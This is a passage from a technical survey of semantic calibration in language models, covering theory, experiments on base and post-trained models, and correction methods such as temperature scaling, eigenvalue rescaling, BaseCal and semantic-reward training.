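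Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a large group of questions, but the leading meaning is right for only 60% of them. Multiply the probability of every string in the leading cluster by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3. The leading cluster now has a probability of 0.6 and the others share 0.4. The average log loss changes by

$$-0.6 \ln \tfrac{6}{7} - 0.4 \ln \tfrac{4}{3} = 0.092 - 0.115 = -0.023$$

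The adjustment lowers the loss without using any information about which questions the model gets wrong or how the reference answers are worded. If the leading meaning had been right for 70% of the questions, any adjustment of this kind would have raised the loss.

In general, the adjustment multiplies the probability of each string in the leading cluster by $e^{\tau(q)}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The function τ can take a different value at each level of confidence. In the example, τ(0.7) is ln(9/14), or −0.44. As one increases the adjustment from zero, the loss begins to change at the rate

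$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(q)\,(q - y)\big]$$

where y is 1 if the leading meaning is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rate is zero for every possible τ only if the average of y equals q at every level of confidence, which is the definition of semantic calibration. Log loss is convex in the adjustment, so if small adjustments don't reduce the loss, larger ones can't either. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this family lowers its expected loss.

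They also prove a version for models that are nearly calibrated. For log loss, it implies that if the best adjustment lowers the loss by g, the expected calibration error is at most √(g/2). In the example, g is 0.023 and the bound is about 0.11, close to the actual error of 0.10.

The next difficulty is that the adjustment applies to whole strings, while a language model chooses one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model can make the same adjustment by multiplying each next-token probability by

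$$1 + \big(e^{\tau(q)} - 1\big)\,g_i$$

and rescaling. Here $g_i$ is the probability that the finished answer will belong to the leading cluster, given the text so far and the candidate token. Suppose the leading meaning in the example is Paris. The table shows the effect on three possible first tokens.

| First token | Chance that the answer will be Paris | Factor | Change after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
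| Paris | 1 | 0.643 | × 0.86 |
| London | 0 | 1 | × 1.33 |
| The | 0.7 | 0.75 | none |

"Paris" becomes less likely and "London" more likely. "The" could begin a sentence naming either city, so its probability stays the same and the adjustment takes effect when the model reaches the name.

To make this adjustment, the network needs its semantic confidence before it starts the answer and an updated value of $g_i$ at each token. If it can already compute both easily, the adjustment requires only a small addition to the network.

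### What remains a conjecture

Applying the two theorems above to real models requires an unproven assumption that training will find any adjustment that is easy for the network to learn. A fully trained base model should then have none left to make. This is plausible, since pretraining is a long search for ways to reduce log loss, but training could miss a small addition to the network that would make such an adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues also acknowledge that several steps of the argument still lack formal definitions and proofs.

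The conjecture reduces to a testable rule. A base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers are distributed by meaning. For example, a model that would answer "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time when asked for Australia's capital only has to predict those two shares, not which city is correct. Researchers can therefore check the condition without knowing the right answers.

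The rule simplifies the theory in two ways. It covers only what the model can predict before its first token, which is probably when prediction is hardest. It also requires the whole distribution over meanings, although the theorem needs only the probability of the most likely one.

The theory also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. No base model trains only on trivia or only on math problems, so Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if they had been trained on the test distribution. They outline an extension of the theorem in which a model is calibrated on several kinds of question at once, provided that it can distinguish between them. Under this extension, a base model that can distinguish history questions from geography questions should not be underconfident on one subject and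 overconfident on the other.

Calibration over meanings probably does not extend to questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such questions, but they would not be surprised if models were miscalibrated on it, because its questions do not resemble a representative sample of the training text. Such a test also has few easy questions to balance a model's confident errors.

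The argument does not extend to full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the meanings together. The adjustments involved could depend on the entire list of probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider the set of such adjustments too large for a model to learn. The theory therefore gives a reason to trust the probability of the most likely meaning, but not necessarily the probabilities of the other meanings.

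### Base models that answer directly

The main experiments include more than 650 evaluations of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each evaluation tests one model on one of four question sets, with one style of answer. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were hard for earlier OpenAI models. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level math problems.

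The researchers asked for answers either in a word or short phrase or in a complete sentence. For the math problems only, they also asked for answers after step-by-step reasoning. They used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled fifty answers per question at a temperature of 1. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, but fixed its smoothing width at 0.05 to make the results more comparable with those from binned measures.

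Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on both math and factual questions and in both short phrases and complete sentences. The sentence prompts deliberately included examples with varied wording, so a model could spread its probability over many phrasings. The models were still calibrated, which supports the view that calibration depends on the distribution over meanings and not on the wording.

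Nakkiran and colleagues found that small models were about as semantically calibrated as large ones, even though they made more mistakes. Across base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary enough to reflect how often they are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

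The temperature of 1 matters because the theory is about the distribution the model learned in training. In an earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised a probability of 0.8 to 0.94. If the original probability was calibrated, answers with a confidence of 0.94 would be right only 80% of the time.

Image classifiers are much less consistently calibrated, although they also train on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models monitor log loss on text outside the training set and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of classifiers care more about the error rate, so they often continue training while log loss on new images rises. Late in training, the error rate of the ResNet that Guo and colleagues examined fell while its log loss rose. Rescaling its confidence would have reduced its loss on new images, so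 it did not meet the condition for calibration.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* offers a related explanation, based on the difference between a model's error on training data and on new data. Models with a small difference are well calibrated, and changes that shrink the difference, such as using more data or a smaller model, also tend to improve calibration.

### Post-training

The theory doesn't predict whether a model will be semantically calibrated after training on rewards or preferences, because that training doesn't minimise log loss. A model might stay calibrated if the later training only slightly changed the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

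In the experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. This fits the earlier example in which a model earns the most reward by always giving the answer with a 70% chance of being right. Its semantic confidence then approaches 1 while its accuracy stays at 70%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, which does not penalise a model for being confident when it is wrong.

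A comparison of three related models suggests that the training objective affects calibration. The first is the base model Mistral 7B. The second went through supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss, and the third went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning. When the models answered in sentences, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

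This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated models because all three models share the same pretraining. But it covers only one model family, and DPO also added training on different data. A stronger test would train two copies of a model on the same extra data, changing only the objective.

The published accounts of this finding differ slightly. In the 2025 preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning breaks calibration. In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, they attributed the effect to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader wording covers DPO, which, unlike reinforcement learning, does not generate answers and reward them. Taken literally, it also covers supervised fine-tuning, which harmed calibration much less in the Mistral comparison and which the theory treats like pretraining.

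Post-training also worsened calibration on multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU and found that post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, even without the usual chat format.

Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, so comparisons of calibration error between models need care. A model that gives the same answer every time a question is repeated has a semantic confidence of 1, so its calibration error equals its error rate. That is 0.40 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.10 for one with 90%, although neither model shows any uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error among overconfident models beyond the one this limit creates. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration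 Rankings Reverse*, argue more generally that raw calibration measures are unreliable for comparing models and that a fair comparison must account for accuracy.

### Chain-of-thought answers

The theory predicts calibration only if a model can anticipate its own distribution of answers, which it usually can't do for a hard math problem that it solves step by step.

Reasoning caused miscalibration on both sets of math problems. Base models that were well calibrated when they gave a number immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first, so the subject matter alone can't explain the calibration errors. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

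Underconfidence arises because the most common answer can be right far more often than any single attempt. Suppose a base model has a 60% chance of reaching the right number on every problem in a set, and its mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. In 50 samples, the right number then appears about 30 times, while each wrong number appears only a few times. The most common answer is almost always right, but its semantic confidence is only about 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was usually right but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

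In this example, 0.6 is still a good estimate of the chance that a single attempt is right. It is a poor estimate of the chance that the most common answer is right, which is what semantic calibration concerns. By contrast, if a calibrated model that answers directly gives two meanings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its leading answer is right 60% of the time, but a single sampled answer is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

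An adjustment that raised the probability of the most likely answer would reduce the underconfident model's log loss. To apply it, however, the model would have to predict which final number is most likely while still writing its first steps. Near the end of a faulty solution, it can predict that this solution will conclude with 24, but not necessarily that most other solutions conclude with 18. The adjustment may therefore be too difficult to learn.

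### Testing whether models can predict their answers

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested this explanation more directly, using GSM8K and five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA) to each model, which is a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. For each question, they sampled fifty answers from the original model, kept only the final number from each, and trained the adapted model to produce those numbers immediately.

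For chain-of-thought answers, the adapted model had to predict the final answer the reasoning would reach, correct or not, without generating the reasoning first.

The researchers scored the prediction by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the adapted model's log loss on the sampled answers minus the original model's semantic entropy. A perfect prediction has a divergence of zero. If the true shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the adapted model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the log loss is 0.362 and the entropy is 0.325, so the divergence is 0.037. The researchers measured it on 2,000 questions held out from the adapter's training.

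Testing five models with three answer styles gave 15 results. Models that could predict their answers well also had low calibration error. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The adapter test explains this last result, which is an exception to the calibration one might expect when a base model answers directly.

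The pattern supports the theory, but it is a correlation across 15 points from one family of models and one set of questions. Difficult reasoning might make answers hard to predict and separately harm calibration in some other way. An experiment that made a model better at predicting its own answers, without changing anything else, would give more direct evidence of a cause.

### A different result for long scientific answers

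In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report results that are hard to reconcile with these findings. They tested post-trained models on science and math questions. Some were reasoning models, whose responses averaged 4,194 tokens on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. The share of samples that agreed on an answer was well calibrated across model families and data sets, while stated confidence and P(True) were not.

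The researchers present this as an extension of the earlier work, which they say covered only short, one-step answers. But Nakkiran and colleagues had tested chain-of-thought answers to math problems and found them poorly calibrated. If both sets of results are right, they probably differ because the two studies asked their questions and measured calibration differently.

For the multiple-choice data sets, Müller and colleagues showed the model one option at a time and had it reason about whether that option was correct. Having only two possible verdicts limits how underconfident the model can be. In an open-ended problem, the right number can be the most common answer with a share of only 0.4 if the wrong attempts scatter across many numbers, so low shares can go with high accuracy. With two verdicts, the wrong attempts all agree, so a right verdict with a share of 0.4 loses to the wrong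 one, and the leading verdict always has a share of at least 0.5.

The verdicts are also easier to get right, because with four options and one right answer, a model that rejects every option is correct 75% of the time. The study's arithmetic questions are closer to the earlier experiments, because the model has to produce a number without seeing any options.

The researchers summarize their results mainly with the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when confidence doesn't match accuracy. If bins with confidences of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 had accuracies of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be overconfident by 20 percentage points in every bin. The correlation also gives each non-empty bin equal weight, so a bin with very few answers can influence it as much as one with thousands. The researchers also reported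 ECE and examined reliability diagrams, which they describe as well aligned.

Müller and colleagues also used smaller samples, with ten responses per prompt and 250 questions from each data set, compared with fifty responses and up to 10,000 questions in the earlier study. They left base models out of this part of the study because those models did not understand the long-form tasks well enough. Their results therefore can't show whether post-training made the shares better or worse calibrated.

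In both studies, sampled answers contain useful information after post-training. Müller and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: separate attempts can produce different answers even when the model is highly confident at the end of each one. They also warn that the method fails when a model repeats the same error, when a question has several valid interpretations, or when the software groups answers incorrectly, though they found no sign that these problems were systematic in their tests.

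The earlier study is stronger evidence on whether the shares can serve as probabilities for open-ended questions, because it tested this directly on both base and post-trained models. The newer study shows that agreement can still predict correctness well after thousands of tokens of reasoning, at least when the answers are numbers or verdicts on a given option. A post-trained model's semantic confidence may therefore separate reliable answers from unreliable ones even if it is too high or too low as a probability.

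## Correcting calibration over meanings

Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence but never its prediction. In a language model, temperature scaling adjusts token probabilities, but the confidence that needs correcting is confidence in an answer's meaning. Temperature scaling can therefore change which answer is most probable.

### What temperature does to meanings

In the earlier example, a model can phrase the right answer in seven ways, each with probability 0.1, and the wrong answer in one way, with probability 0.3. If each phrasing is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the eight probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots instead and rescales those to sum to 1.

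| Temperature | Right answer (seven phrasings) | Wrong answer (one phrasing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer becomes the most probable. At a temperature of 2, confidence in the most probable answer rises, whereas a higher temperature always lowers a classifier's top probability. Raising the temperature moves probability towards the rarer strings, and more of those strings express the right answer.

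The effect also depends on where in the answer the wordings diverge. Suppose instead that the first token settles the meaning, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and later tokens only choose among the seven phrasings. The software rescales each step separately, so the right answer now gets 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. The two models give the same probabilities to the same eight wordings at a temperature of 1, yet raising the temperature increases semantic confidence in the first model and reduces it in the second. Only a test on real answers can show whether a given temperature will increase or reduce semantic confidence.

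One could avoid the problem by leaving the sampling alone and relabelling the cluster shares. If unanimous samples turn out to be right 75% of the time, a user can read a share of 1.0 as 0.75. This never changes the leading answer, but it can't distinguish questions with the same share. Suppose a model divides its probability between two answers, giving the leading one 0.999 on one question and 0.95 on another. Ten samples will all agree 99% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second, so relabelling must often treat the two alike. If each answer is one token, a temperature of 2 lowers the two probabilities to 0.97 and 0.81, and the samples are then unanimous 73% and 13% of the time. Changing the temperature can therefore improve the ranking of answers as well as their calibration.

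### One temperature for every token

In *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) examined whether the method used for classifiers can also calibrate a language model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. They tested pre-trained and fine-tuned models on questions with and without supporting passages, and concluded that a single temperature works well when applied appropriately.

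Lamb and colleagues ran a fuller test in their 2026 paper, using three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted a temperature to the tokens of the reference answers, using about 60,000 questions from each data set. They kept 2,000 more for choosing settings and another 2,000 for the final test. They sampled ten answers per question at the fitted temperature and clustered them by meaning. The table shows the calibration error of semantic confidence, measured like ECE but with the same number of predictions in every bin. It also includes results at 0.5 and 1, two fixed temperatures that earlier studies used.

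| Model | Questions | Worse fixed setting | Better fixed setting | Fitted temperature | Value fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
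| Qwen2.5 7B | SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| Ministral 8B | TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Ministral 8B | Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
| Ministral 8B | SQuAD | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the paper attributes the worse fixed-temperature results to a temperature of 1 and the better ones to 0.5. These labels are probably swapped. Every fitted temperature in the table is above 1, so 1 should be closer to the best setting than 0.5 is.

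The correction helped most on Natural Questions, where the models were badly overconfident, and slightly harmed calibration on SQuAD. In this study the SQuAD prompts included the passage with the answer, and the models were right about 95% of the time, so they had little overconfidence to correct. The fitting method may also set the temperature higher than is needed to calibrate confidence over meanings, because log loss on tokens penalises a model for failing to predict the reference answer's wording.

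Ranking usually improved too. On SQuAD, the AUROC of Qwen's semantic confidence rose from 0.618 at the better fixed setting to 0.726. But Ministral's fell from 0.748 to 0.728 on Natural Questions.

Two corrections more flexible than a single temperature did worse overall. Adaptive temperature scaling uses a small neural network to predict a separate temperature for each token, and a version of Platt scaling fits two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. With Llama on Natural Questions, their calibration errors were 0.149 and 0.168, compared with 0.057 for the single temperature. Lamb and colleagues argue that the adaptive method reduces its loss by fitting filler words, which have little to do with the meaning. A single temperature has the advantage here of treating filler words the same as names and dates.

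The researchers graded leniently, drawing up to four answers from the largest cluster and counting the model as right if any matched the reference. When a cluster mixes right and wrong answers, this method raises measured accuracy and can hide some overconfidence.

A higher temperature can reduce accuracy if the user receives a sampled answer. Greedy decoding could still produce the answer, but the confidence would then describe the largest cluster, which may have a different meaning. Lamb and colleagues found that taking the answer from the most confident cluster usually gave better rankings. With Qwen on SQuAD, count-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.780 with the cluster's answer and 0.707 with a greedy answer.

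The method needs reference answers for each kind of question, because the researchers refitted the temperature for every data set. Qwen's fitted temperature was 1.75 on SQuAD and 2.41 on Natural Questions, so a value fitted to one would probably be wrong for the other. Lamb and colleagues defend refitting as a light version of the usual practice of adapting a model to each task.

### Rescaling eigenvalues

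Temperature can also act after sampling, on a summary of the answers' embeddings. Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, represent each of m sampled answers by an embedding e of length 1 and compute

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i e_i^{\top}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are never negative and sum to 1, like probabilities. If all the answers have the same embedding, the largest eigenvalue is 1. If all the embeddings are at right angles to each other, m eigenvalues equal 1/m.

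Between these extremes, the largest eigenvalue can be far above the largest cluster's share. Suppose 60% of the answers have one embedding and 40% another, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Semantic confidence is 0.6, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.90 because the two embeddings are so similar. The researchers give a real example from TriviaQA, where the question was what Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood have in common. Of 20 answers from Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, eight correctly named the film industry and twelve wrongly specified film-making in the Indian subcontinent. The largest eigenvalue was 0.81.

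The correction raises each eigenvalue to the power 1/T and rescales:

$$\lambda_i' = \frac{\lambda_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \lambda_j^{1/T}}$$

The largest eigenvalue stays the largest, so this temperature can't change the leading direction of meaning. It also leaves the answers unchanged. With T = 2, the 0.90 in the constructed example becomes 0.75. In the film example, the fitted temperature of 2.51 lowered 0.81 to 0.29.

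Gruber and colleagues fitted T on 300 questions per data set by minimising a matrix version of log loss, which compares D with the embedding of the reference answer. They then tested three models on about 1,700 other questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. All six fitted temperatures were above 1. They take this as evidence that current models are systematically overconfident. However, they sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes any model's answers more alike and probably explains part of the result.

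For Phi-4 Mini on TriviaQA, the calibration error of the largest eigenvalue fell from 0.36 to 0.21. Fitting the sampling temperature, as Lamb and colleagues do, lowered it only to 0.30, but that method was at a disadvantage because it minimises a different error. The largest eigenvalue's AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.742 to 0.794 for Phi-4 on Natural Questions and changed by 0.01 or less in the other five cases.

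A calibrated eigenvalue of 0.75 means, roughly, that the reference answers to questions with the same matrix D are as concentrated in one direction as the model's answers are, not that the model has a 75% chance of being right. Gruber and colleagues also plotted the eigenvalues against ordinary correctness and found that rescaling improved the match, although they had not fitted T for that purpose. The method does not reduce accuracy, but it requires reference answers. Similar results with a second embedding model suggest that it doesn't depend on one particular network. However, the researchers fitted and tested each temperature on the same data set, so how well the method works on new kinds of question is unknown.

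### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

Reference answers are often unavailable for the questions people actually ask. BaseCal, a method from Tan and colleagues, uses the base model in their place. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the software then feeds the question and answer to the base version of the same model and averages the probabilities it gives to the tokens:

$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

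Here y is the answer and n is its length in tokens. Running the answer through a second model takes extra time and memory. Another version reduces both by training one linear layer to convert the post-trained model's final hidden states into those of the base model. It then needs only that layer and the base model's output layer. Neither version changes the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

The table shows the ECE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column is ordinary temperature scaling, which needs labelled answers.

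| Questions | Model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Linear layer | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |

BaseCal removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA and about half of it elsewhere. Across three model families and these four datasets, the correction that uses labels did better than the base model's probabilities in 11 of 12 cases. BaseCal is therefore the better choice mainly when no labels are available. It also requires access to the base model, which many companies do not release.

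The remaining error is less surprising because BaseCal averages token probabilities for a single string, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found base models calibrated over meanings when they sampled many answers. As with length normalisation, easily predicted tokens can raise the average even when the base model is uncertain about the token that determines the answer.

Multiple-choice answers avoid this dilution. On MMLU, BaseCal lowered Llama's ECE from 0.107 to 0.038. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* describes an earlier method that also needs no labels. It fits a temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities close to the base model's. That method reached an ECE of 0.047, but it works only with listed options. Tan and colleagues report that their linear layer also generalises well to questions outside its training data.

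### Changing the training

A developer can instead try to prevent the overconfidence. Huang and colleagues (2025) apply label smoothing during instruction tuning, when a model learns from example responses. Training normally assigns the whole target probability to the example's next token. With smoothing of 0.1, that token gets 0.9 and the rest is split equally among all tokens in the vocabulary, so the loss no longer falls as the model's probability for the example's token approaches 1.

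Label smoothing acts on tokens, needs no labels beyond the example responses, and treats filler words and facts alike. If a model learned these smoothed targets exactly for a fully predictable text, it would sample a wrong token at about one position in ten, and only 12% of its 20-token answers would have no wrong tokens. Reasonable token probabilities would not by themselves give reasonable probabilities over meanings.

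Preference tuning, which usually comes later, causes overconfidence of its own. Tan and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that attributes this to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response almost exclusively. The remedy is calibration-aware fine-tuning on questions from the relevant domain. This requires labelled answers, and because the work uses multiple-choice questions, it calibrates the model's confidence in the answer options. Success in one domain would not guarantee calibration in another.

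Yu and colleagues work directly on meanings by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each training question and gives answer j the reward

$$r_j = Q_j + \lambda\big[Q_j a_j + (1 - Q_j)(1 - a_j)\big]$$

Here $Q_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $a_j$ is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three repeat the same mistake and one makes a different mistake. With λ = 1, the reward is 1.43 for each right answer, 0.71 for each repeated mistake and 1 for the lone mistake. A reward for correctness alone would be 0 for every mistake.

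This reward makes agreement a sign of correctness, but a calibrated model does not get the highest reward. In the earlier question, two answers have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. With λ = 1, a model that gives them in those proportions averages 1.16, while one that always gives the likelier answer averages 1.4. If the best available answer has only a 30% chance of being right, always giving it averages 0.6, while scattering over unrelated wrong answers gets 1. The reward therefore trains a model to repeat its best answer when that answer is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise to give answers that disagree. Consistent with this, when Yu and colleagues trained Llama without the correctness term, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples.

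The full reward did much better. The researchers trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. Three of these sets were not used in training: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which contains web searches. The table gives the ECE for each set and a plain average over the three new ones.

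| Model | Test questions | Before training | Correctness reward only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.295 | 0.257 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three new sets | 0.132 | 0.162 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.115 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three new sets | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.109 |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.097 |
| Mistral 7B | Three new sets | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.141 |

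Error fell on every new set, by more than half for Qwen but only slightly for Llama. All the sets consist of factual questions with short answers, so the test doesn't cover a change as large as the one from trivia to mathematics.

CSR needs reference answers for training, and it improved accuracy less than reinforcement learning with the correctness reward alone. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18.8% to 27.0% with CSR and to 30.8% with the correctness reward alone. Averaged over the four sets, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 2 percentage points for each model.

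In these tests, Yu and colleagues measure confidence as $e^{-SE}$, where SE is semantic entropy, rather than as semantic confidence, the share of answers in the largest cluster. If ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1, $e^{-SE}$ is 0.45 and semantic confidence is 0.7. Because $e^{-SE}$ is never higher than semantic confidence, a model can look calibrated when measured by $e^{-SE}$ and still be overconfident when measured by semantic confidence.

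The researchers also estimated confidence from the same samples in other ways, which helps to separate the effect of training from that of the confidence scale. In one, a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) learned from labelled examples to predict correctness from the overlap in wording among the samples. With this correction, Llama had an average ECE of 0.029 without CSR, slightly better than the 0.031 with it. Mistral's was 0.039 without CSR and 0.028 with it, and only Qwen's fell substantially, from 0.115 to 0.061. CSR raised AUROC for all three models, from 0.750 to 0.792 for Llama, from 0.699 to 0.816 for Qwen and from 0.656 to 0.713 for Mistral. A developer with labelled answers can therefore correct much of the calibration error without retraining the model. Retraining also makes the samples disagree more often on the questions the model gets wrong, which the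 correction cannot do.

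## Calibration of answers that make several claims

The methods described so far suit questions with one short answer. A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs answering the same request rarely mean exactly the same thing. Suppose a model writes two short biographies of a chemist. In one, she was born in Leeds, studied at Oxford and won a medal in 1970. In the other, she was born in Leeds, studied at Cambridge and wrote three textbooks. The biographies agree about her birthplace, disagree about her university, and otherwise cover different topics.

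Neither biography entails the other, so the clustering algorithm puts them in separate clusters. Ten biographies like these would form ten clusters, with a semantic entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers, and a semantic confidence of 0.1. Both figures would be the same whether all ten biographies named Leeds or each named a different town.

Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the new sentence might describe a person's family on one attempt and their profession on the next.

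In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) applied semantic entropy to whole biographies written by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They converted the entropy to a confidence score, which had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.47 with the share of correct claims in each biography. Scoring each claim separately and averaging the scores gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73.

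### Claims and passages

A confidence in a long answer means little unless it is clear whether it refers to the whole answer or to each claim. If a passage makes ten independent claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, then on average nine are right, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

The claims in a real passage are rarely independent. If the model has confused two people with the same name, most of its claims may be wrong together. When a passage makes ten claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, the whole passage also has a 0.9 chance of being right if the claims are always all right or all wrong. If every passage instead contained exactly one error, 90% of the claims would still be right, but no passage would be entirely right. Calibrated confidence in each claim therefore doesn't determine the chance that a passage is free of errors.

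The choice of unit makes a large difference to measured accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues graded 65% of the claims in GPT-4o mini's biographies as correct, but only 35% of the sentences. A sentence often contains several claims, and one error is enough to make it wrong. The claim figure also leaves out subjective statements, which the sentence figure includes.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines calibration for both claims and passages. Claim-level calibration requires, for example, that 80% of the claims with confidence 0.8 are true. Instead of marking a passage right or wrong, the paper compares the share of its claims that are true with the average confidence of all its claims. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) also grades whole answers on a scale, such as 0 to 5, and compares the distribution of grades with the model's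 confidence in each grade.

Averaging confidence over a passage can hide calibration errors in individual claims. Suppose each passage has five claims with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5, and across all passages 70% of the claims at each confidence level are true. The average confidence and the average share of true claims are both 0.7, so the passages look calibrated even though every claim's confidence is off by 0.2.

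*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families and found higher calibration error for claims than for passages. With the best method for Llama 3 8B on biographies, ECE was 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for passages. The paper also compares Brier scores, which were 0.178 for claims and 0.033 for passages, but that gap exaggerates the difference in calibration. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every claim in a passage and 70% of them are true, the passage-level Brier score is 0, while the claim-level scores average 0.21.

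### The biography experiment

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to paragraphs by turning each claim into questions with short answers. They built a data set, FactualBio, by asking GPT-4 for biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers labelled the claims by hand and found 45 to be false.

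For each claim, the procedure was as follows:

1. A language model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer, given the preceding text.
2. GPT-4 answered each question three times, in as few words as possible.
3. The software clustered the three answers together with the original claim and computed the count-based entropy.
4. It averaged the entropy over the six questions.

The entropy of four answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.56 if one differs and 1.39 if they are all different. If a claim has six questions, and the answers all agree for four of them, one answer differs for the fifth and all four differ for the sixth, the claim's score is the mean entropy, (0.56 + 1.39)/6 = 0.32. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so the researchers assigned the maximum uncertainty to a question if more than half of its answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

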